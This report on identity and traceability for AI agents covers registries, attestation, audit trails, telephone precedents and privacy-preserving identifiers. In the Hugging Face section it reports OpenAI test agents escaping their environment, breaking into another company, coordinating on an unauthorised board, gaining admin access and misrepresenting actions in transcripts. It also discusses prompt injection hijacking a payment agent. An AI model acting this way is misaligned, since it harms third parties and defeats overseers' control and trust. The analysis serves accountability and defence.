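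A clone on the same server could still request signatures from the trusted program, so the program has to tie each key to one running process and reject requests from any other.

Attestation can't tell clones apart either, because both have the same program file and run under the same account. It can still stop an attacker's own program from obtaining the assistant's credential. To tell copies apart, the vendor has to give each one a new key and a new run number when it starts, as each restored machine takes a new chunk of numbers. A run that resumes from a saved session can keep its number if the vendor issues a new key and cancels the old one.

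### A valid signature from a hijacked agent

These defenses don't help if the fraudster misleads the agent itself. When the importer's assistant acts on the false bank details in the fraudster's email, it is running approved software, its key has never left the hardware, and the signature on the $8,000 payment is genuine. Drake acknowledges that a compromised agent can still use its own key and act under its own identity. Zou and colleagues place prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an agent reads, outside the scope of their protocols.

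Chan and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A trusted third party, such as the deployer or an auditor, could search the agent's conversation for injected instructions while the agent is running and add a certificate to its ID if it finds none. But the third party would see the whole conversation. An alternative is to test how the agent behaves and link the results to its ID.

Neither check would necessarily have saved the importer, because a message announcing new bank details looks like ordinary correspondence. The bank can use a valid signature to identify which run sent the request, but it still needs its own rules for unusual payments, such as phoning the importer before it pays a new account.

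### The Agent Identity Registry System

Drake's *Agent Identity Registry System* draft, revised in October 2026, instead gives each lasting agent one permanent identifier with no prefix. At its top levels, it ties each identity to a physical device.

The draft sorts identities into five tiers by where the agent's key is:

| Tier | Location of the key | What a second identity requires |
|---|---|---|
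| Sovereign | A TPM, the security chip or firmware built into many computers | Another TPM |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Another card or token |
| Enclave | A secure area of a processor | Often just another key |
| Virtual | Protected storage run by a cloud operator | The cloud operator's cooperation |
| Declared | Ordinary software | Another key |

To enroll at the sovereign tier, an agent goes to a registrar, a company that competes with others to serve agents. The registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate for the TPM and sends a challenge that only that TPM can answer. The registry then checks that nobody has used the TPM for another identity. The TPM stays reserved for good, even after the agent retires, so someone who buys the computer second-hand can't use it to enroll a different agent at this tier.

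The purpose is to make it expensive for one person to pose as many people. If a ticket seller accepted only the top two tiers, a tout who wanted 10,000 identities would need 10,000 devices, which would cost $500,000 at an assumed $50 per security token.

An agent may enroll several devices as backups. If it loses its only device, nobody can restore its control of the identity. This is deliberate, because otherwise a thief could claim to have lost the device and enroll a new one.

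An identifier looks like urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg. The last part has 20 random consonants from a set of 19, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ possibilities. It doesn't show the issuer or the date. Drake leaves out vowels and rejects striking patterns because people might otherwise enroll agents in bulk and keep the identifiers that looked valuable. Agents can get a memorable name separately from a registrar, which may charge for it.

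Drake argues that only one organisation can run the central database, because a second registry would let the same chip obtain a second identity. A governance authority, which doesn't exist yet, would accredit the registrars and could replace the database's operator.

When an agent deals with a bank, the agent's registrar issues a token that lasts about five minutes, and the agent signs each request with its own key. The bank must first look up which registrar currently serves the agent's identifier, and it rejects a token from any other registrar. This lookup replaces the prefix check, since the identifier contains no prefix.

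Only the agent can end its identity. The governance authority can suspend a registrar, but that affects all of the registrar's agents equally, and each can move to another registrar. The drawback is that a fraudster's agent keeps its identity, and every bank has to block it separately. Blocking is somewhat effective at the top tiers, because the fraudster needs another device to get a new identity.

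Drake has a commercial interest in the design. He runs 1id.com, a registrar built on it, as well as both services that the draft lists as accepting its tokens. The draft is an individual submission that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted. The trial registry can create and check identities but can't yet carry out the draft's other operations on them, and Drake has tried the latest version of the TPM test on only four TPMs.

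### Permanent identifiers compared with prefixes

The best argument for an identifier without a prefix is that an agent can keep it when changing vendors. Suppose the importer moves its assistant, with its memory and permissions, to a rival vendor. In a registry of blocks, the new vendor has to issue a number from its own block, and the bank has to approve the assistant again or follow a link from the old number. In Drake's system, the importer would enroll a device at the new vendor, remove the old device and keep the identifier. Vendors would find it harder to keep customers who stay only because switching is a nuisance.

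Prefixes make checking simpler because the bank can verify a chain of certificates on its own, whereas Drake's system requires a lookup for each agent. If 100 million agents each contacted ten relying parties a day, the operator might have to answer 11,600 lookups a second. That is feasible, but an outage at the operator could leave banks unable to check agents that were new to them.

The physical tiers also depend on honest registrars. Drake concedes that a dishonest registrar could invent device fingerprints and pass off software keys as hardware keys, and that the central database would not detect it. The bank would have to judge the registrar's reputation, much as it would judge a block holder's.

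Requiring one device per identity also doesn't suit data centers. A server normally has a single TPM, even if it runs assistants for 1,000 customers. Only one of those assistants could use it for a sovereign identity, and the other 999 would each need a separate plug-in token or a lower tier. Drake's system is meant for separate, lasting agents like these. It doesn't number every run, so OpenAI's 10,000 agents, by contrast, might have needed only one device between them.

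Most of them would probably be in the virtual tier, where the cloud operator can create as many keys as it likes. The bank would then have to trust the operator, just as it has to trust a block holder. Drake's top tiers make more sense for robots and for assistants that run on their owners' computers.

A registry could combine the two designs. Runs would keep their numbers under the vendor's prefix, and a durable agent that might change vendors could have a second, permanent identifier. The vendor's credential would contain both identifiers. Vendors could also keep their main signing keys in hardware, which would take a few devices per company rather than one per agent.

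### InterSAGE's identity card

Zou and colleagues put more information into the credential. A central or federated registry signs an identity card for each agent, with its identifier, its public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have. The card also ties the agent to its developer, a hash of its code, the person or company that operates it, and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who steals the operator's login therefore can't present different code as the developer's.

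A sub-agent's card can't grant more permissions than its parent's card or stay valid longer. Unlike Drake's registry, this one can revoke a card, which also revokes the cards of all the agent's descendants. That would suit the bank better after a fraud, but it lets the registry shut down any agent.

Each new release of the software has a different code hash, so it would presumably need a new card. The hash also does not cover the conversation, so the card stays valid after the assistant reads the fraudster's email.

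*InterSAGE* reports no measurements. Zou and colleagues leave speed tests, formal proofs and trial attacks to later papers, so it is unknown how many cards such a registry could issue per second.

The procedure two agents use to identify each other also needs a correction. In the paper, each agent signs a random number that it chose itself, so the recipient can't tell whether the signature is new or whether someone recorded it during an earlier exchange with another agent. The paper's 60-second limit on each number doesn't solve this, because the signature doesn't cover the time. Each agent should sign the number that the other one sent, as the assistant does when it signs the bank's.

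## Tracing an action back to a responsible party

A valid signature lets the bank identify the run that requested the $8,000 payment. To trace that run's number to a person or company, the bank still needs records held by several organisations.

Identifying the person or company is separate from explaining why the payment happened and from deciding who is legally liable for the loss. In the importer's case, the identifier leads to the importer, the explanation leads to the fraudster's email, and the importer, the vendor or the bank could bear the loss.

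### From the bank's log to the importer

The bank starts with the identifier in its log, 0000a7c3-0002-8f19-8000-00000000002a, and needs five records:

| Link | Record needed | Who keeps it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to identifier | Log entry with the identifier, time and signature | Bank | The log contains only the importer's login |
| Prefix to block holder | Current and past holders, with dates | Registry | The vendor has changed owners or closed |
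| Identifier to run | Start and end times, setup, parent run | Vendor | The vendor deleted or altered the record, or won't share it |
| Durable agent to customer | Account and contract | Vendor | The customer signed up with false details |
| Customer to human | List of staff who may instruct the assistant | Importer | Several people share one login |

Tracing can fail before anyone contacts the registry. If the assistant uses the bookkeeper's own access token, the bank's log lists the bookkeeper as the sender and doesn't show that software made the payment. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, points to a remedy available in OAuth since January 2020, a single token that names both the person who delegated a task and the agent that carries it out. With such a token, the bank could log both the bookkeeper and the agent's identifier. Darinor says most agent software doesn't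 use this option.

At the second link, the registry needs a history of who has held each prefix, as well as the current holder. Suppose a rival buys the vendor in March, and in June the bank investigates a payment from January. The bank has to ask the rival for the records, but it also needs to know that the old vendor had the contract with the importer at the time. If the vendor has closed, the bank needs to reach whoever holds the deposited copies of its records. If the registry lets holders stay off the public list, as the IEEE does, it must still be able to name them to investigators.

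The vendor might alter a record to hide its own mistake. Hood proposes that each record of an agent's action include a hash of the agent's previous record. If the vendor changes record 57, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 58. The vendor could recalculate record 58 and everything after it, but the agent also sends each record's hash with its messages, and the vendor can't change a copy that the bank has stored. Hood would treat any break in the chain as evidence of forgery or omission. That seems too strict, since a machine can lose records accidentally when it crashes.

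A vendor in another country may ignore the bank. The police can ask that country's government for help, but this can take months, and the vendor may meanwhile delete the conversation on its usual schedule. The bank should therefore immediately ask the vendor to preserve the records, even if it can't yet force the vendor to hand them over. The registry has more leverage than the bank because it can suspend the vendor's block. It could make every block holder agree in advance to preserve records within a day of a complaint.

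The last two links lead to a human. In their later paper, Chan and colleagues use the term "identity binding" for checking someone's legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a license plate, which connects a car to its driver through a registry. The person's name could be available only to authorised parties, for example for legal action.

Hood goes further and requires every agent to have an owner whose identifier resolves to a document with the owner's legal identity. Other systems would treat an agent without such an owner as experimental, even if it otherwise seemed trustworthy. A payments vendor could meet this requirement because financial companies already have to check who their customers are, but the provider of a free chatbot may have only an email address for each user.

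### Legal entity identifiers for block holders

The registry also needs a reliable way to identify the company that holds a block. Names are unreliable because companies change them and several may have similar ones. A better option is the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code used in finance to identify companies and other organisations. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system and publishes each organisation's name, address and registration details.

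Legal Entity Identifiers (LEIs) also come from delegated blocks. The first four characters identify the issuer that assigned the code, and that issuer chooses most of the rest. An organisation can later move its LEI to another issuer without changing the code, so the prefix doesn't necessarily identify the issuer that maintains it now.

Anyone can copy an LEI from the public list. A verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a signed credential that lets an organisation prove an LEI is its own. GLEIF authorises the companies that issue vLEIs, and a further credential can show that a particular person has authority to act for the organisation. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports on a GLEIF paper that presents verifiable organisational identity as critical to payments by agents.

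A registry could use vLEIs as follows:

1. The vendor's finance director signs the application for a block with a credential for that role.
2. The registry checks the signatures back to GLEIF and confirms that the director may act for the vendor.
3. The registry stores the vendor's LEI with the prefix 0000a7c3.
4. If the vendor changes its name, the bank can still find it under the same LEI.

This makes it harder for an impostor to obtain a block in the vendor's name, but it doesn't show that the vendor is honest. Even a shell company with no staff can have a genuine LEI. Organisations have to renew their LEIs every year, and if one has lapsed, the published details may be out of date. The importer's assistant doesn't need its own LEI, because the vendor's records connect it to the importer.

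### When one deployer serves another

The payments vendor probably doesn't run its own model. It may pay a model company to process each request, and it may sell the assistant through an accounting firm. Each of these companies knows only its own customers. The model company has an account for the vendor but may never have heard of the importer.

In their earlier paper, Chan and colleagues say that a deployer that builds a product on another deployer's system should link its own ID to the other deployer's ID, or include the same information, so that the end user can see both. They also want services to pass IDs on. For example, a bank that carries out an agent's payment should give the recipient the agent's ID.

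The identifier that reaches the bank should come from the company that can name the customer. If it came from the model company's block, the bank would have to ask the model company, which would refer the bank to the vendor, which might refer it to the accounting firm. Each extra company makes the trace more likely to fail. If each one answers nine requests in ten, an investigator who needs answers from four companies succeeds about 66% of the time.

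The model company's records still help explain what caused an action. The company should number each request it processes, and the vendor should store that number with the run's identifier. If the model is later found to have been faulty on a particular day, the model company can send the vendor a list of affected requests, and the vendor can work out which customers to warn. The request numbers also help if the vendor disappears, because the model company may still have the text it processed for the run.

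### Lineage links and scam calls

The phone scammer in Chan and colleagues' example is harder to trace because the scammer's agent makes the calls through sub-agents at several deployers. Each sub-agent gives the telephone service an ID that names its deployer and links to the original agent, and the service stores the ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the deployers, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links back to the original agent and its user.

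These lineage links record which instance created which others. Suppose the agent started ten sub-agents at each of four deployers, and only one victim complains. The police look up the sub-agent that made the call, find its parent, and get a list of the other 39 from the parent's record. Without lineage links, they would find one account at one deployer. They might not learn about the other three deployers until more victims came forward or someone noticed that the same payment card had paid for all four accounts.

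Chan and colleagues caution that IDs might only save time in investigations that were already possible. Without IDs, the police could get the sub-agents' IP addresses from the telephone service, if it had kept them, and ask Internet providers who was using those addresses. But a sub-agent's IP address may well belong to its deployer's data center, in which case the police would still need the deployer to identify the customer.

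The scammer can avoid the links between parent and child agents by copying text by hand. One agent writes the script for the calls, and the scammer pastes it into a new chat at each deployer. Each deployer sees a person starting a conversation, so it has no parent agent to record. Forty pastes might take an hour, and a short program could do thousands. Each agent that receives the script still has an identifier and a customer account behind it, but nothing connects the accounts.

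Lineage links are most useful when nobody is trying to hide. For example, if an honest company's agent started 500 helpers that flooded a hotel's booking line, the hotel could use the links to trace them all to that company and have them stopped with one call.

A scammer might also give a false parent number to shift blame to someone else's agent. A deployer that receives a request for a sub-agent should therefore ask the parent to sign the request with its own key, and should keep the signature.

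### What happened with telephone numbers

Telephone companies have issued numbers from delegated blocks for decades. In the United States, a carrier receives blocks of 10,000 numbers that share their first six digits, or 1,000 that share their first seven, and assigns individual numbers to customers.

A phone number's prefix used to identify the carrier, but customers can now keep their numbers when they switch, so carriers have to look up a number's current carrier in a shared database. Carriers also supply numbers in bulk to Internet phone companies, which pass them on to their own customers, so the carrier in the database may not know who is using a number. A registry for agents would face the same problems if it let agents keep their identifiers when they changed vendors, or let block holders pass identifiers on to resellers.

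Caller ID was also easy to forge, because the calling side could supply any number and the network passed it on unchecked. The remedy is a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's provider signs each call and states how much it knows about the caller. The three levels could also work for agents:

| Level | What the caller's provider vouches for | Possible equivalent for an agent |
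|---|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer and knows that they may use this number | The vendor has checked the owner's legal identity and the agent's permissions |
| B, partial | It knows the customer, but not whether they may use this number | The vendor has an account for the owner but hasn't checked who they are |
| C, gateway | It knows only where the call entered its network | The vendor is passing on a request from another company's agent |

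The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, required large providers to use STIR/SHAKEN in the Internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller providers had later deadlines. The STIR/SHAKEN signature also contains a code that the signing provider can use to find where the call came from, much as a block holder can look up a suffix.

A call may arrive unsigned if it passes through older telephone equipment, which can't carry the signature. Investigators then rely on traceback. They ask the provider that delivered the call which company handed it over, ask that company the same question, and continue until they reach the provider where the call began. An industry group coordinates these requests, and FCC rules give providers 24 hours to respond.

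Both methods were used in a case from January 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party official who was not involved. Lingo Telecom had signed the calls at level A, relying on its customer's assurance that the number was legitimate. The signature made a forged number look trustworthy, but traceback led investigators to Lingo and its customer. Lingo later paid a $1 million penalty.

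A registry for agents would need similar penalties. A vendor that marks all its agents as fully checked will attract customers who don't want anyone to check them, so the penalty for a false statement has to exceed what the vendor gains from making it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their cybersecurity skills, but at first neither company knew whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by autonomous agents and said the company did not know which model they used. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine and had reported the attack to the police.

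OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the two companies linked the breach to OpenAI's agents on 20 July. After an internal alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because an attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI publicly named itself five days after the disclosure.

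If the agents' requests had contained OpenAI's prefix, Hugging Face could have phoned OpenAI as soon as it noticed the attack. But the agents escaped a test environment through other people's accounts and services, so if the scheme had relied on them to present their own identifiers, those requests would probably have carried none. OpenAI could have attached identifiers automatically to all traffic leaving its network, but the agents also sent commands through somebody else's server, which would have had to pass the identifiers on.

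Relying on names can also implicate the wrong people. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account of an outside party's role on 30 July. The agents had used a system that an unknown party set up and labelled "CyberGym", the name of an existing cybersecurity test, but the system had a feature that the original CyberGym doesn't provide. Anyone can choose such a label, so it is weak evidence of who runs a system.

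Identifiers could have helped more inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, mostly to run AI agents that read the records for them.

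METR had to match more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board with the agents that sent them. The agents had chosen their own names, often based on their tasks. One called itself PHASEONE10841, and another with the same task later took a similar name and became its successor. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of the agents' project. To check how much of the board's activity its set of about 1,300 transcripts covered, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity.

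Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, partly because machines had reset, and they gave no times for individual actions. About 7% contained actions that the agents had deliberately misrepresented, though METR found only small tests of this technique. The resets are a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of forgery, as Hood proposes.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this work if the server that held the messages had stamped each one with the sender's run number. METR could then have sorted the messages by sender and counted the participants directly. The stamps would have to come from software that the agents couldn't control, with copies stored elsewhere, because agents later gained administrator access to that server.

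Run numbers wouldn't have shown how much each agent contributed. During its active periods, PHASEONE10841's successor sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed work on to others. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Lineage links wouldn't show these connections, because OpenAI's test had launched all the agents separately and the coordinator hadn't created any of those nine.

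To reconstruct how agents influenced each other, an investigator needs a record of which run wrote each message and which runs read it. Even that may not be enough to divide responsibility, because if 700 agents shared their discoveries, removing any one of them might have changed nothing. The server would also need to record which run created each file, since agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found and used material that earlier agents had left on the server.

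OpenAI ran all the agents, so the company is responsible for their actions regardless of which agent did what. Those details matter more to the engineers who have to prevent another attack. Limiting how many agents can take orders from a single source might help if one coordinator recruited most of the others, but it would do little if each agent would have joined anyway.

### The AUDIT session in November 2026

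Engineers have started to discuss standard records for such investigations. At its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the Internet Engineering Task Force held a 90-minute session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability, or AUDIT. The agenda covered privacy, the difference between logging and auditing, and uses by consumers and by companies that manage cloud services. It set aside half an hour for open discussion of the scope of a possible working group, and the rules barred presentations of proposed solutions.

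The session took some time to arrange. Kühlewind (2026) requested one in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, arguing that agents are hard to audit because they increasingly act for users across many services and organisations. The IETF declined the request in July.

The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft, says an auditor should be able to reconstruct the whole chain from what the user intended to what the agent did, including every delegation and authorisation. In the importer's case, that would include the bookkeeper's instruction to pay overdue invoices, the note with the false bank details and the bank's acceptance of the payment. A later IETF version lists payments and long-running agents among the uses.

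Older login methods could leave gaps in such a chain. When the organisers described their plan on a mailing list, Sweeney, an engineer at cred.ninja, asked for guidance on chains where one step uses a cookie or an API key (a fixed password for programs). If the importer's assistant passes a task to a currency-exchange agent that logs in to the bank with such a key, the bank may know which company owns the key but not that the importer's assistant started the task.

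Companies also need a way to check permissions that a stranger has issued. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes that each delegation should only reduce an agent's authority. Suppose the importer lets its assistant spend $10,000 a day, and the assistant lets the currency-exchange agent spend $2,000. The currency-exchange agent should not be able to give a sub-agent a $5,000 limit. With existing tokens, the bank often has to trust the issuer to enforce such limits. If the bank could check every step itself, it could refuse a payment that relied on the $5,000 limit, and an investigator could see which agent had tried to exceed its authority.

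Flanagan, who attended the November meeting, warns against confusing authority with identity. Knowing which software sent a request does very little to establish whether the sender was allowed to make it. The identifier in the bank's log therefore has to come with a record of what the importer had permitted.

### Liability after identification

Suppose the vendor's software had given the assistant a summary that left out the importer's instruction to phone suppliers about new accounts. The bank would still trace the identifier to the importer through the registry. But the explanation would now include a fault in the vendor's software, and the importer might have a claim against the vendor.

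Flanagan gives a simpler example, an agent that books a trip over the user's budget. Investigators can know which agent made the booking and for whom, yet still disagree about who should pay. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on infrastructure, note that the employee who uses an agent, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them may also share responsibility. Linking the agent to one of these parties is useful even then, because investigators can start there and find the others.

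Courts and regulators can also reach different conclusions about the same person. In the New Hampshire case, investigators identified political consultant Steve Kramer as the person behind the calls. The FCC fined him $6 million in 2024, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following year.

After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) suggested that liability for rogue agents would probably fall on the company that created them. Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, which could matter in a criminal case but doesn't rule out a negligence claim. If someone sued OpenAI for negligence, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the case would concern the company's own precautions, so the court might not need to know which of the 700 agents did what.

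## Limiting what an identifier reveals about users

An identifier that lets a bank trace a fraudulent payment can also let companies track honest customers across purchases. MAC addresses, which distinguish devices on a network, raised the same problem earlier. Because people carry their phones with them, a record of where a phone's address has appeared also shows where its owner has been.

### How MAC addresses became a way to track people

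A phone that isn't connected to Wi-Fi looks for networks by broadcasting short messages called probe requests. Each one contains the sender's unencrypted address, so any receiver nearby can read it. For years, this was the phone's permanent MAC address, so a shop with a cheap receiver by the door could count its visitors, time how long each one stayed and recognise them a month later, even if they never used its Wi-Fi.

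The IETF published two overviews of the problem in 2025. One of them, *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* by Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, cites a newspaper report that London's street bins were tracking people's smartphones. Researchers have tracked people too; *UJI Probes* (2023) lists early studies that used probe requests to follow people's movements and analyse their social relationships.

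Apple responded in September 2014 with iOS 8, which gave iPhones a random, changing address while they searched for networks. Microsoft and the makers of Android phones followed. Most of these random addresses are local ones. The IEEE added randomisation to the Wi-Fi standard only in 2018.

### How well random addresses worked

Early versions of address randomisation worked badly. Martin, Mayberry and colleagues (2017), in *A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices*, collected about 66 million probe requests over two years. They could defeat the protection on about 96% of Android phones, mostly because the phones never randomised their addresses or sometimes went back to the permanent one. Another attack worked on every phone they tested, including iPhones. If someone who already knew a phone's permanent address sent it a "request to send", a routine Wi-Fi message, the phone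 replied even while it was using a random address.

In *Three Years Later*, Fenske, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested 160 phone models in a shielded box and found that new phones with up-to-date software generally protected their owners well. In public places, the share of probe requests with a permanent address fell from 81.6% in 2016 to 56.0% in 2019 and 2020, though neither sample was representative. Some phones randomised their addresses only when idle, so a tracker who knew the owner's number could expose the permanent address by calling. Others changed their address but kept numbering their messages in sequence, so message 811 from one address and message 812 from another a moment later had probably come from the same phone.

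Other details, such as the list of Wi-Fi features a phone supports, can still identify it. Puig, Michaelides and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Break Wi-Fi Privacy?*, used these details to sort probe requests from 22 phones and matched 89.6% of them to the right phone. That figure overstates the method's accuracy because one phone sent about a third of the requests. The average accuracy per phone was 66.5%, and for five phones it was zero. The best result relied on simulated signal strengths from three receivers, although leaving these out made little difference.

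### What changing addresses broke

Later phones also used random addresses after joining a network, which caused trouble for network operators. Henry and Lee list the effects in *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses*, the other IETF overview. If a phone changes its address during a video call, the network treats it as a new device and the call breaks up. A server that assigns IP addresses may run out, because it keeps reserving them for phones that seem to have left. Parental controls stop working when a child's tablet gets a new address, and support staff can't look up last week's fault unless someone knows which address the device had at the time.

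The IEEE has since repaired the Wi-Fi standard with two amendments, both more than a decade after Apple's first random addresses. According to IEEE (2025), the first, 802.11bh, keeps sessions, customer support and fault-finding working for devices that change their addresses. IEEE's *P802.11bi* describes the second, 802.11bi, as "Enhanced Service with Privacy Protection" and says the project was approved in February 2021. IEEE published that amendment on 23 October 2026.

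A registry for agents could go the same way, so it is better to build in privacy from the start. If anyone can read a permanent, unique identifier and use it to track people, users will want to avoid it, and vendors will compete to help them, perhaps by giving agents meaningless numbers or none at all. So many honest agents would then lack a usable identifier that services would have to accept agents without one, and fraudsters could hide among them.

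### Linking purchases through an agent's number

Suppose Nadia has a personal assistant from a vendor with the prefix 0000c19f. The assistant's durable number is 00b91d4, so in the 128-bit layout every identifier it presents begins with 0000c19f-00b9-81d4. On Monday it orders folic acid from a pharmacy. On Tuesday it asks a property site about two-bedroom flats, and on Wednesday it asks a recruiter which employers offer good maternity leave.

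If the three companies sell their logs to a data broker, the broker can match the first 16 digits and work out that one person is probably pregnant, moving house and looking for a job. When the assistant has a pram delivered, the shop's log adds her name and address to this profile. In their 2024 paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues compare this kind of tracking to cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser.

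An agent's requests can also reveal more than web browsing does. Flanagan contrasts visiting several airline websites with asking an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out. The airline doesn't need most of this information.

The prefix alone can reveal too much. Suppose the six-person sensor firm has its own block, and one of its agents asks a supplier for the price of 50,000 humidity chips. The supplier looks up the prefix and learns that the firm is planning a new product. Changing the suffix doesn't help, because all the firm's agents share the prefix. The firm could pay to keep its name off the public list, but that would help only until the supplier received one order with the firm's address on it.

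The firm would be better off using numbers from a vendor with thousands of customers, but only if those customers are varied. If a vendor makes assistants only for blind people, every shop can tell from the vendor's prefix that the user is blind. Such a vendor should take its numbers from a larger company's block.

Chan and colleagues describe further risks:

- Incident reports contain times and details that could help someone identify the user, even if the identifier itself says nothing about them.
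- Services may press for more information about users in order to predict fraud, and then rank them. A ranking could unfairly shut some people out, much as software for detecting abusive language has been biased against African American English.
- Advertisers and political campaigns could recognise a long-lived assistant and feed it text designed to influence its advice to its user.
- If agents with IDs come to deal mainly with one another, people may have to accept all this or be left behind.

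For these reasons, they recommend requiring IDs only where agents can do serious harm, such as in large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs keep using services.

### Four ways to show services less

The first option is a new identifier for each session. The vendor could replace Nadia's durable number with the one reserved for one-off chats, so that the shops see only a new run number each time. The vendor can still trace a complaint because it knows which run was hers. But the pharmacy won't recognise her assistant when it comes back about a missing parcel, and a troublesome agent that the pharmacy blocks on Monday can return under a new number on Tuesday. If the assistant visits five shops in one session, the shops can still link the visits by comparing run numbers, so the vendor needs a new number for each shop as well.

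The second option is a different identifier for each relying party. Phones already do something similar with Wi-Fi, since recent versions of Android and iOS keep one random address for each network and use it again on the next visit. Zúñiga and colleagues describe a related method for IP addresses, in which a computer hashes details of the network together with a secret key. A vendor could calculate

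*public number* = *H*(*secret key*, *durable number*, *name of relying party*)

where *H* is a hash function. The pharmacy gets the same result every time and the property site gets a different one. Nobody without the key can tell that they belong to the same assistant. (If the number is short, the vendor should check for collisions.)

The pharmacy can now recognise the assistant and block it permanently. But if it publishes the number of an agent that cheated it, other shops won't recognise that number. Only the vendor can link the agent's different numbers, so a fraudster with a careless vendor could cheat one shop after another. The vendor also has to decide what counts as one relying party. A payment company that serves 10,000 shops should get a different number for each shop, or it could link all of Nadia's purchases by itself.

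The third option is to encrypt the suffix so that only the block holder can read it. In the 128-bit layout, the durable number and the run's number take up 90 bits. The vendor could use 16 of the run's 62 bits to count the services contacted during that run, and encrypt all 90 bits with a secret key. Each contact has a different count, so each gets a different suffix. The identifiers stay unique if the cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs. Services lose the same things as with a new number for each session, but the vendor can decode any suffix with the key, without storing a list of them.

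Hashing the number without a key would be a mistake, because someone could work out the original. This happened with some phones that sent a second identifier in their probe requests, calculated from the permanent MAC address. Martin and colleagues describe how researchers prepared a table of possible addresses and the identifiers they produce, then looked up the original address. A durable number has only 268 million possible values, and a laptop could hash them all in about a minute.

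The fourth option is to disclose selected attributes. The vendor could certify that Nadia is over 18, that it has checked her identity and that her assistant may spend up to $500. It hashes each fact together with a different random number and signs the list of hashes. To buy wine, the assistant gives the shop the fact about her age and its random number. The shop hashes the two, finds the result on the signed list and learns nothing about the other facts. But two shops could recognise the same list, so the vendor should sign a new one for each shop.

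Chan and colleagues warn that whoever receives an attribute, such as a user's identity, can pass it on. If an agent shows only attributes, the wine shop also has no number to quote in a complaint, so showing attributes works best with an encrypted suffix.

| What the service sees | Can two services link the user by it? | What the service gives up | Who can trace the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed durable number | Yes | Nothing | The vendor |
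| New number for each session | Only within a session | Recognising or blocking a returning agent | The vendor, if it keeps a list |
| Different number for each service | No | Sharing warnings with other services | The vendor |
| Encrypted suffix, new for each contact | No | Recognising or blocking a returning agent | The vendor, as long as it has the key |
| Selected attributes only | No, if the vendor signs a new list each time | A number to quote in a complaint | Nobody, unless the vendor keeps copies of the lists |

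None of these remedies helps much if another identifying detail stays the same. A run's public key is as distinctive as its number, so the assistant needs a new key for each shop. When the IETF tested random MAC addresses at its meetings in 2014 and 2015, it found that other identifiers in the traffic could still identify a person. A delivery address or card number links purchases whatever the agent does, so the remedies protect searches and enquiries better than purchases. Even an assistant that gives neither may be recognisable if it always asks for gluten-free food and step-free access.

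Henry and Lee propose that a device show its permanent address only to networks it fully trusts, use separate long-lived addresses on networks it partly trusts, and use temporary ones elsewhere. Nadia's assistant could likewise keep one number for her bank and another for her pharmacy, and use encrypted suffixes for casual enquiries. The bank could still set a spending limit, because it would see the same number every day.

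### Decoding one identifier under a court order

Suppose another customer of Nadia's vendor has an assistant with the durable number 004e2a7. The assistant uses a stolen card to rent a $3,000 camera and has it left in a parcel locker, and nobody returns it.

1. Before the assistant contacts the rental firm, the vendor's software encrypts its durable number, run number and contact count. The resulting identifier is 0000c19f-9e41-8d07-b35c-61f2a8e90d74.
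2. The vendor signs a credential for this identifier. The rental firm checks it and stores it with the order. The firm can look up the vendor from the prefix, but the suffix tells it nothing about the customer.
3. When the camera is overdue, the firm complains to the vendor and the police. The vendor decodes the suffix internally, suspends the assistant and preserves its records. It doesn't tell the firm whose assistant it was.
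4. The police show a judge the rental record and evidence that the card was stolen. The judge orders the vendor to identify the account behind this one identifier.
5. The vendor finds the account under 004e2a7, gives the police the holder's details and logs the disclosure.

The police never receive the key, so they can't decode the other identifiers in the firm's records. The order should also specify whether they may see what else the assistant did, because its durable number can be used to look up its whole history.

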